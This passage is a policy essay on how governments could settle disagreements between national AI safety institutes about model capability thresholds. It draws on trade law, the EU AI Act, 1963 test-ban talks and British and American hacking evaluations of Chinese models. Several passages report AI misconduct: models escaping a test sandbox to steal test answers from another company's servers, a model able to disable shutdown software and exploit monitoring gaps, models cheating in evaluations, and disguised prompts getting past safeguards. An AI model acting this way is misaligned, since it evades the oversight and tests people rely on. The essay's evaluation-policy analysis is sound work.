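All four conditions have to hold. Japan failed on the last two in a case about the codling moth, a pest that can travel in imported fruit. Japan allowed imports once exporters had shown that their treatment killed the moth, but it required new tests for each variety of fruit, even if the treatment had already worked on another. The United States objected. Japan argued in part that the requirement was provisional, although it had been in force for 48 years. The judges found that Japan had neither looked for the missing evidence nor reviewed the measure in a reasonable time.

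An AI agreement could copy all four requirements but replace "reasonable" with a number of days. A would have to state the basis for its finding, take part in further tests and accept a review date.

Lang criticises the case law because a government that neglects its research seems to lose the right to keep the measure. Lang thinks the neglect should count as a separate violation and the government should be ordered to do the research, because the measure itself may still be justified. In the AI case, under the appeal body's approach, a possibly dangerous model would be released because A had been lazy or uncooperative. Lang's approach would keep the model off the market, which would reward A if it was stalling on purpose. Handing the test to another institute when A misses a deadline would avoid both problems.

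Lang also argues that governments should be able to take provisional measures after completing a risk assessment, if new evidence emerges or they notice a risk they hadn't considered. This will happen often with AI, since a better scaffold can bring out an ability months after every institute has cleared a model. The agreement should let an institute reopen a case, but only with evidence it couldn't have presented the first time.

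The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to AI systems. A national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the law first orders the company to correct it, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system and must notify the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified under the article's eighth paragraph, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*.

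If another country's authority objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. A justified measure then applies in every member state, while the country that took an unjustified one must withdraw it. For practices that the act prohibits, the limits fall to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision, which is close to what a dispute about a frontier model would need.

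This procedure applies a fixed rule in favour of the more alarmed authority, followed by a ruling. A recital in Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024) specifies that it covers AI systems that are high-risk, prohibited or in breach of transparency duties, so it wouldn't apply directly to a dispute about what a general-purpose model can do. Both precedents are also milder than an international either-rule. In each case, a government that acts alone keeps a product out of only its own market, whereas A's finding under an either-rule could stop B's company from releasing a model anywhere.

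### What if an institute abuses the rule?

The main objection is that, under an either-rule, one hostile institute could stop a rival country's model whenever it liked by reporting that the model had crossed the threshold. The institute wouldn't need to forge anything, because it could choose the harshest of several defensible tests.

The both-rule has the same weakness in reverse. B can protect its own country's company by reporting that it found nothing, and deliberately finding nothing is even easier than inventing an attack. Any rule based on two findings gives one side a veto over either releases or halts, so the objection is a reason to make the veto harder to abuse, whichever rule governments choose.

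The most useful safeguard is to require a reproducible demonstration, which a common protocol could do for results from an institute's own tests. The halt would end if institute A couldn't demonstrate its reported result to institute B or a third institute within, say, ten days. A demonstration will sometimes take many attempts. If an attack works 10% of the time, as the one in the Kimi K3 test appeared to, observers need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Some true findings will fail the requirement because A can't share a secret method or dangerous biological instructions, even with cleared observers.

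The requirement could still be well worth adopting. Suppose it cuts each institute's false alarms from 10% to 2% and raises its misses from 30% to 35%. The either-rule would then miss about 12% of dangerous models instead of 9%, but would halt only 4% of safe ones instead of 19%.

A demonstration doesn't prevent A from choosing a trivial ability and calling it dangerous. The agreement could prevent this by requiring A to apply the same test to its own country's models and halt any that perform at least as well. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the Chinese model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Under that rule, an American institute that wanted to halt Kimi K3 for its result would have had to halt those American models first.

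Time limits reduce but don't eliminate what a hostile institute can gain. If A halts every new model from B's leading company for 60 days, the company stays two months behind its competitors for as long as A keeps doing it. The agreement should therefore allow one halt per model and count a minor update as the same model, unless A has new evidence.

Governments can also penalize institutes for repeated unfounded findings, but it is difficult to do this without punishing honest mistakes. An honest institute with a 10% false alarm rate will raise about two false alarms in every 20 safe models it tests, and has only about a 4% chance of raising five or more. An institute that raises five could be required, for the next year, to get another institute's support before halting a model. But it may take years for an institute to test 20 safe models, and by then it could have delayed several important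 releases.

Large penalties would deter more abuse, but they would also discourage honest institutes from reporting danger when they are unsure, which is when an early warning is most useful. It seems better to keep the penalty small and rely mainly on the demonstration. An institute that lost its power to halt models could still publish what it found, and its government could still keep the model out of its market.

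## The case for letting both findings stand

A panel or a fixed rule replaces two findings with one. An international body could instead leave the conflict unresolved. It would ask both institutes what they tested, what they inferred and which threshold they applied, publish the answers with both findings, and let each government decide. Nobody seems to have proposed this procedure for national AI institutes, but publishing findings in a standard format, as the Paris Declaration promises, would supply much of what it needs.

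### How much risk to accept

Suppose institutes A and B agree on a 5% chance that a model could help criminals cause $100 billion of damage in each of their countries. The expected damage is $5 billion in each. A's country buys its AI from abroad and would lose $2 billion if the model stayed off its market. B's country is home to the developer and would lose $10 billion. A's government should restrict the model and B's should not, although the institutes agree on the facts. A's threshold for restricting the model is a 2% chance of that damage, and B's is 10%. Further tests might change the 5% estimate, but they couldn't show that either threshold was wrong.

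In 1963, talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests stalled over a similar number. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil. They had reduced their demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. In a joint letter included in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning".

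A month earlier, Macmillan had estimated the chances of catching a secret test in *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*. If one of about 25 unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union each year was a secret test, seven inspections would give the West roughly a one-in-four chance of catching it, and three would give about one in nine. Repeated cheating would be easier to catch. If five of the 25 events were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would find at least one test 84% of the time, and three would find one 50% of the time.

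Seismologists could help estimate these odds, but they couldn't say which were good enough. Macmillan thought that even low odds would deter cheating, because public exposure would embarrass the Soviet government. He also remarked that laymen kept discussing the technical side while "the experts always tell us that it is a political problem". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

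Domestic politics also shaped the numbers. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept two to four inspections, persuaded the other Soviet leaders to agree to two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Even close allies like Britain and the United States disagreed. They routinely shared information about the talks, but Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the State Department thought the British were too soft on verification.

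In January 1963 the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, and both sides shared measurements of background noise, but substantive differences remained, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on those meetings. Science could still have helped them compromise. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that almost three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two remote areas with little of military value. He suggested keeping Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two or three for those areas alone.

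On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years. The talks are good evidence that how much uncertainty to tolerate is a political choice. But they give little support for leaving such choices unreconciled, because the governments had to drop the part of the ban they disagreed about.

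### Acting on a minority scientific view

Trade law supports the broader claim that a government may sometimes act on a scientific opinion that most experts don't share. The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members must base such restrictions on a risk assessment, unless the measures are provisional. In 1998 the WTO's appeal body ruled that the assessment needn't follow the majority scientific view. It said a responsible government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", and that the case for allowing this is stronger when the risk is life-threatening and imminent.

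The EU lost anyway. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but didn't examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, had estimated that eating such meat would cause one case of breast cancer per million women. The judges observed that a one-in-a-million risk could mean up to 371 cases in the EU, but they gave the estimate little weight against the contrary studies because it didn't come from Lucier's own research on meat residues.

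An AI body that copied this standard would reject a finding based only on general research about models and hacking. It would accept one based on sound tests of the disputed model, even if every other institute disagreed.

The EU commissioned new risk assessments and kept the ban. When the dispute returned in 2008, the WTO's appeal body said that a panel reviewing a government's risk assessment should check that the science comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable, that the reasoning is coherent, and that the results justify the restriction. The panel must not decide whether the assessment is correct. But the panel in this case had surveyed its experts and sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion it found most specific and best argued.

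One of those experts, Dr Cogliano, described a disagreement that a vote couldn't have settled. The EU said nobody could identify a safe level of the hormone oestradiol, while the United States and Canada said there was one and that the residues were below it. Cogliano told the panel that the evidence demonstrated neither claim and that the two sides relied on "different assumptions". A and B could be in the same position if they disagreed about whether a model that can attack undefended machines could also attack defended ones.

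An international body could usefully apply the 2008 test without judging the model itself. It could examine each institute's methods and reasoning, reject any finding that failed, and publish both findings if both passed.

### What a single verdict would hide

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, the two institutes' reports would divide like this:

| What the institutes report | Number of models | Share that are dangerous |
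|---|---|---|
| Both find danger | 106 | 92% |
| They disagree | 228 | 37% |
| Neither finds danger | 666 | 3% |

If an international body announces that a model has crossed the threshold only when both institutes find that it has, its "not crossed" verdict covers the last two rows, and about 11% of those models are dangerous. A hospital that read only the verdict would treat them all alike, although a disputed model is almost fourteen times as likely to be dangerous as one that both institutes cleared. Pressure to agree could also lead the institutes to adjust their findings towards each other, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

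The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after the Bletchley summit, shows how a large group can publish disagreement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. For AI progress until 2030, it treats a plateau, continued growth and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible.

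The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the probability of losing control of AI "particularly contested" and listed the missing evidence. Some experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe, according to a passage quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). If the report had included only the middle view, readers wouldn't have known that some experts thought loss of control was likely. Sayash Kapoor, who contributed to the report, says in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that setting out where experts disagree is useful in itself, because those areas often need more work.

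But a body can publish dissent and still make a decision. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* lets the chair decide when the advisory panel can't agree. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel* (2024) adds that the report can note any remaining dissent. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) similarly proposed notes of dissent and two-thirds votes for the UN's scientific panel where consensus fails. An international body could likewise rule on a model and publish both findings alongside the ruling. The risk of hiding information is therefore a reason to publish both findings, but not to avoid ruling between them.

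### Whether governments would accept an outside ruling

A better reason to avoid a ruling is that powerful governments may never agree to be bound by one. Daley comes close to this position, arguing that no technical protocol can decide what remaining risk "Washington, Beijing, or any other capital should accept". The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was blunter in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

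China's calls for more international cooperation don't make a neutral arbiter much more likely. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets the new organisation in Shanghai as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI rules. A body that either country dominated would struggle to get the other to accept its rulings.

The hormone dispute shows that governments may resist a court's rulings even after they have accepted its authority. The EU kept its ban after losing in 1998, and the United States and Canada imposed sanctions in return. European exporters still faced those sanctions when the WTO (2008) adopted the second ruling, which didn't settle whether the revised ban was legal. In 2009 the EU and the United States made a deal without either side changing its view of the science. The EU kept the ban but compensated the United States by letting in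 more American beef from untreated cattle, and the United States phased out its sanctions.

Governments do sometimes hand over such decisions. EU members accept binding rulings on medicines, but they do so inside a legal union that took decades to build. The leaders who called for a new UN institution in September may be willing to go some way in that direction, but the leaders of the United States and China, which have the leading developers, were not among them. A system in which each government keeps its own decision could start without waiting for those two countries.

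### When the risk crosses a border

Letting both findings stand works well when each government's decision mainly affects its own people. An American who eats hormone-treated beef doesn't expose a European to the hormones. Similarly, if institute A finds that a closed model gives dangerous medical advice and institute B doesn't, A's government can keep the model out of its hospitals while B's allows it.

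Hacking is different, especially if the model is open-weight. If B's government allows a company to publish the weights, criminals anywhere can use them against A's hospitals. A ban in A's country would mostly stop people who obey the law. It could also be expensive. Chatham House argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the largest American companies' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

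A model can also cause harm abroad before anyone sells or publishes it. Chatham House recounts that during an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test. A government could not have protected a company on its territory from such an attack by keeping the models off its market.

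In these cases, a government can make a choice that is sensible for its own country but bad for the world. Suppose releasing a model would cause $50 billion of expected damage worldwide, a tenth of it in B's country, and bring B's country $10 billion in benefits. B's country gains a net $5 billion, so its government allows the release, and everyone else loses $45 billion. The claim that a public may choose its own level of risk now counts against leaving the decision to B, because most of the people at risk can't vote in B's country.

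Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a ruling B ignores would leave A just as exposed as having no ruling, and that a published finding gives other countries time to prepare. If A explains which weaknesses the model can exploit, network owners can fix them even though B allows the release. Daley makes a similar case for an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs. An agreement to give warning is weaker than a limit on capabilities, but it reduces the harm from surprise without requiring either country to stop.

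That reply depends on timing. Daley notes that if monitors detect a prohibited training run only after the developer has finished the model and copies exist, they provide "information, not a warning". The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came four days before the planned release of the weights, which is little time to secure a hospital network. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, even several months might not be enough to prepare a vaccine.

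Defenders can also propose that A's government put pressure on B's, as the United States did with its sanctions over beef. Threatening sanctions might prevent a release if A's government does it early enough. Sanctions imposed after the weights are public would not recall the model, though they could still punish B.

Governments could let both findings stand only for harms that each country can keep out, and provisionally halt open-weight releases and training runs that endanger other countries. They would then have to agree on which rule applies to each dispute. B's government would have an incentive to call a risk domestic whenever its own company wanted to release the model.

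## Can the differences be traced to method?

Joint re-tests and common protocols are worth doing only if conflicting findings usually come from differences in method. Published results offer a way to check this. In 2026 the British and American institutes tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each institute published its own results for the first two, and some of those results seem to conflict.

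Both institutes often report how far a model lags behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. To measure the lag, they find an older model that performs about as well and count the months between the two release dates. The results below come from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI.

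| Model | Tester | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | A simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
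| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | A simulated network attack | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | Both together | A benchmark of writing exploits | 32%, against 76% for leading American models |
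| Kimi K3 | Both together | A simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 |

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: 8 months or 5?

If a treaty had restricted any open-weight model less than six months behind the frontier, it would have covered DeepSeek V4 Pro by UK AISI's estimate of 5 months but not by CAISI's estimate of 8.

The institutes tested different things. CAISI tested hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each domain equal weight, so hacking made up only a fifth of the result. UK AISI tested only hacking. CAISI's one hacking benchmark in that evaluation was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles. DeepSeek scored 32% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46%. UK AISI matched DeepSeek to Opus 4.5, the version before Opus 4.6. Both institutes therefore placed DeepSeek below Opus 4.6 at hacking, which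 resolves most of the apparent conflict.

UK AISI's two results are further apart. Its narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its simulated attack is the same 32-step one that the institutes used on Kimi K3, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. DeepSeek got less far in the attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out seven months earlier. That puts DeepSeek more than 7 months behind the frontier on this test, which is closer to CAISI's figure than to UK AISI's figure for the narrow tasks, and outside the 4 to 7 months in UK AISI's summary.

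UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also points out that when a model stalls partway through an attack, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacks the skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. An agreement that restricted models for "hacking ability" would have to specify which of these two abilities it covers.

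### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a version of item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

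A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{odds for model 1}}{\text{odds for model 2}}=e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$$

CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores of many models at once. For its chart of American and Chinese progress, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then reports capability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, a gap of 460:

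$$10^{460/400}\approx14$$

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about 61% of those that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

The percentages on a single benchmark make the gap look smaller. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the security puzzles and DeepSeek 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 5 times DeepSeek's. This is partly because averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the odds ratio. Suppose DeepSeek has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 53% to DeepSeek's 25.5%, and the odds ratio calculated from those averages would be only about 3.

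A more serious weakness is that the formula gives each model a single capability rating, which assumes that a model better at one task is better at all of them. Opus 4.6 was rated 199 points above DeepSeek, so it should have about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task. Yet DeepSeek scored higher on all three mathematics benchmarks, by 97% to 92% on one. A single rating can summarize overall ability fairly and still predict one dangerous skill poorly. CAISI fitted a separate statistical model for hacking when it assessed GLM-5.2, which is the better approach for a capability trigger.

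The single rating also affects DeepSeek's 32% score on the security puzzles. CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used item response theory to estimate how DeepSeek would have done on the rest. The estimate assumes that puzzles that are hard for other models are equally hard for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's strengths are unusual, the estimate could be too high or too low.

The choice of tests matters more than which of the two institutes runs them. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate of the lag was six months longer, a difference twice the apparent gap between CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI probably set the model up properly, because it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public science benchmark. The lag appeared on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, and CAISI says it had committed to its set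 of benchmarks in advance.

### GLM-5.2 and three unexplained points

GLM-5.2 provides the best evidence that the two institutes can reach the same answer separately. CAISI based its estimate of the model's hacking skill on the security puzzles, ExploitBench and two older benchmarks, while UK AISI used its own 70 tasks. Both concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found this at all four difficulty levels. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the evidence there is limited.

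In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so UK AISI matched it to Opus 4.5 instead. The lag is a coarse measure because the two Opus models came out about three months apart, and moving the match by one model changes it from 4 months to almost 7. If a treaty had set its threshold at "as good at hacking as Opus 4.6", UK AISI could have reported that GLM-5.2 had crossed it on the narrow tasks but not on the network attack, leaving an international body with conflicting findings from the same institute.

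A smaller discrepancy, between GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench, is harder to explain. The benchmark, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% in its report dated 8 July. Its joint assessment with UK AISI, published on 23 July, gave the same model 24%, or 24.4% in the chart that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reproduces.

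Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. CAISI's score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the later score has the same standard error, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more only about 2% of the time. CAISI's July report lists its settings: its own reimplementation of the benchmark, a scaffold tuned to match the public version, and a limit of 300 messages per task. The joint assessment gives no settings for its ExploitBench runs and doesn't mention the earlier score. The institutes updated the assessment on 12 August but didn't explain the difference. They may have run the model again with another message limit, or changed the scaffold or the scoring.

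The 3-point difference had no practical effect, but it would have mattered if a threshold had been set at 23%. It is also more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. CAISI took part in both tests and could probably find the cause by comparing the two sets of logs. Outsiders can't, so nobody has yet publicly traced the difference to method.

### Kimi K3: one joint result

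The institutes tested Kimi K3 together, so there are no separate findings to compare. Their estimate of its overall hacking skill comes from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models use more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never achieved the most dangerous outcome, running its own code on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Zero successes in 41 tasks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

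Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the institutes didn't name the leading American models. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison or work out the lag in months, though the network attack test allows a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average in an earlier UK AISI test, which the security blog appsecadventures (2026) summarises in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Kimi K3 reached step 17, so on this test it was about level with a model released five months earlier.

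The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also listed the ways the simulation was easier than a real attack. It had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that it could be completed.

Estimates of Kimi K3's general ability are not much different. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the model is at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for Chinese open-weight models in general. But Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which blocks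 advanced hacking requests. If so, the training data would have contained little about hacking. An institute that tested general ability and one that tested hacking would then get different results because of the model itself, and changing their methods should not remove the difference.

UK AISI planned to run its narrow tasks on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but its blog lists no such result. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing hacking data from its training.

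### Do these tests understate open-weight models?

The institutes might also agree because their methods share weaknesses. CAISI ran most of its agent tests with Inspect, UK AISI's software, and the standard scaffold that comes with it. UK AISI acknowledges that it didn't look for the settings at which each open-weight model performs best, and that its results are therefore probably slightly too low.

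Settings such as the prompt can change a model's score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. CAISI reports no similar experiment for hacking, where the best prompt and scaffold may take much longer to find.

Token limits are another possible cause. *More compute, more capability*, a separate UK AISI study, found that raising the limits changes both measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. But there is good evidence that the limit didn't distort the comparison on the narrow hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then repeated the exercise with 50 million and its full set of 96 tasks. The scores may have changed, but each open-weight model still matched the same older models. No such check is public for the network attack, where each run was limited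 to 100 million tokens, so Kimi K3 might have got further with a higher limit.

The two institutes' limits are also hard to compare. For the security puzzles, CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including those it rereads, adds another 0.02. Agents reread a lot, because they go back over their earlier work at every step. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new ones, but reads 10 million in total. By CAISI's count, it has used

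$$200{,}000+0.23\times300{,}000+0.02\times10{,}000{,}000=469{,}000$$

tokens, less than half its budget. Under a limit of 2.5 million that counted every token equally, it would have run out long before. A common protocol that fixed a number of tokens without saying how to count them would leave room for exactly the kind of conflict it was meant to prevent.

Giving every model the same number of tokens is a debatable choice. UK AISI estimates that a full run of the network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, an institute that gave each model the same budget in dollars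 could reach a more alarming finding about cheap models than one that gave each the same number of tokens.

Another problem is that outsiders can't examine private benchmarks. One of DeepSeek's worst results relative to American models was on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI built and keeps secret. DeepSeek scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. On a well-known public programming benchmark, the scores were closer, at 74% and 79%. DeepSeek may have seen the public tasks in training, which would make the private benchmark more trustworthy. But PortBench may also just be harder, or test a skill that DeepSeek lacks, and nobody outside CAISI can tell which. This is less of a problem for the security puzzles, which CAISI describes as public.

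Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If one institute counts successes achieved by cheating and another does not, they will report different scores from identical transcripts.

### What Chinese testers have measured

British and American testers share methods and much of their outlook, so a Chinese finding on the same models would be a better test. No Chinese government body appears to have published findings on the dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Chinese institutions test models extensively, but most of their recent public work is on how models behave and what they refuse to do.

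The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the most regular programme. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says Chinese companies could register their models for assessment in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. CAICT also runs a quarterly safety benchmark. The round it published in November tested 26 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the facts, and not for the ability to break into a network. According to 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), the models gave in to users 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst one did so 25.5% of the time.

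A test of 38 Chinese and foreign models comes closer to tracing differences to method. A Chinese data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics asked the models 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. 沈 (2026) reports in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* that direct requests got past the models' safeguards 7.6% of the time, compared with 53.8% when the testers disguised a request as part of a harmless scenario and added examples. About 55% of the models' answers were both fairly reliable and at high risk of misuse.

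CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without a stated criminal purpose. Chinese and American testers therefore seem able to find the same kind of weakness, although they used different questions and CAISI's result covers a single model.

Two Chinese research groups published tests of dangerous capabilities or frontier risks in February 2026, before any of the three models came out. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers autonomous cyberattacks, and the laboratory added 17 difficult scenarios to its own hacking benchmark to test for them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a broader set of tests. Either group could run its tests on DeepSeek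 V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, which would give the first real opportunity to compare Chinese and Western findings on the same model weights.

The nearest Chinese counterpart to the British and American reports is *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a non-governmental group in Beijing. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment covered a later version of the model than the one CAISI and UK AISI tested. If its findings differed from theirs, the update could be the reason. Checking this would require running the same tests on both versions.

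In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Chinese testers can evidently publish unflattering findings about a leading Chinese company's model, but a private group's report doesn't show that a government institute would do the same.

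### What would settle the question

The public record so far moderately supports the view that allied institutes' differences come from method or from the question asked. CAISI and UK AISI gave the same answer when both asked how good GLM-5.2 was at hacking. They seemed to disagree about DeepSeek, but they had measured different things. The change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score remains unexplained, but it is small.

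However, the record covers only three models, all from Chinese companies, so neither institute had to announce that an American or British company's product was too dangerous to release. There also appears to be no public case of two national institutes disagreeing about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold that triggers binding requirements. A few agreements with little at stake can't show how often such a disagreement would have a technical cause.

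The institutes could learn more with fairly little work. CAISI could publish DeepSeek's lag for hacking alone. If it were near 5 months, the range of subjects would explain most of the gap with UK AISI. If it stayed near 8, the tasks, the scaffold or the token budgets would have to explain the gap. For ExploitBench, the institutes would only need to publish the settings and logs behind the two GLM-5.2 scores.

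A stronger test would swap methods, as in a joint re-test, but on many models instead of a single disputed one. Even if method explained the gap in 20 out of 20 comparisons, it could still fail to explain the gap in up to about 14% of cases.

Those comparisons should include models from American companies and at least one institute outside the alliance, because a method that explains differences between allied institutes may not explain those between rivals. They should also include cases where one institute found a dangerous ability and the other found nothing. The institutes may be able to trace such a difference to a better scaffold, but the next scaffold could reveal an ability that both had missed.

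## What does a failure to find a capability prove?

It is easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a test network and other testers can reproduce the result, the model has that ability. If it fails, the testers may have given it a poor prompt, a weak scaffold or too few tokens. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have found the most a model can do.

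In symbols, let $s(e)$ be the model's score when testers put in effort $e$, which covers the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget and any extra training. The model's capability $C$ is the highest score that any effort could produce:

$$C=\max_e s(e)$$

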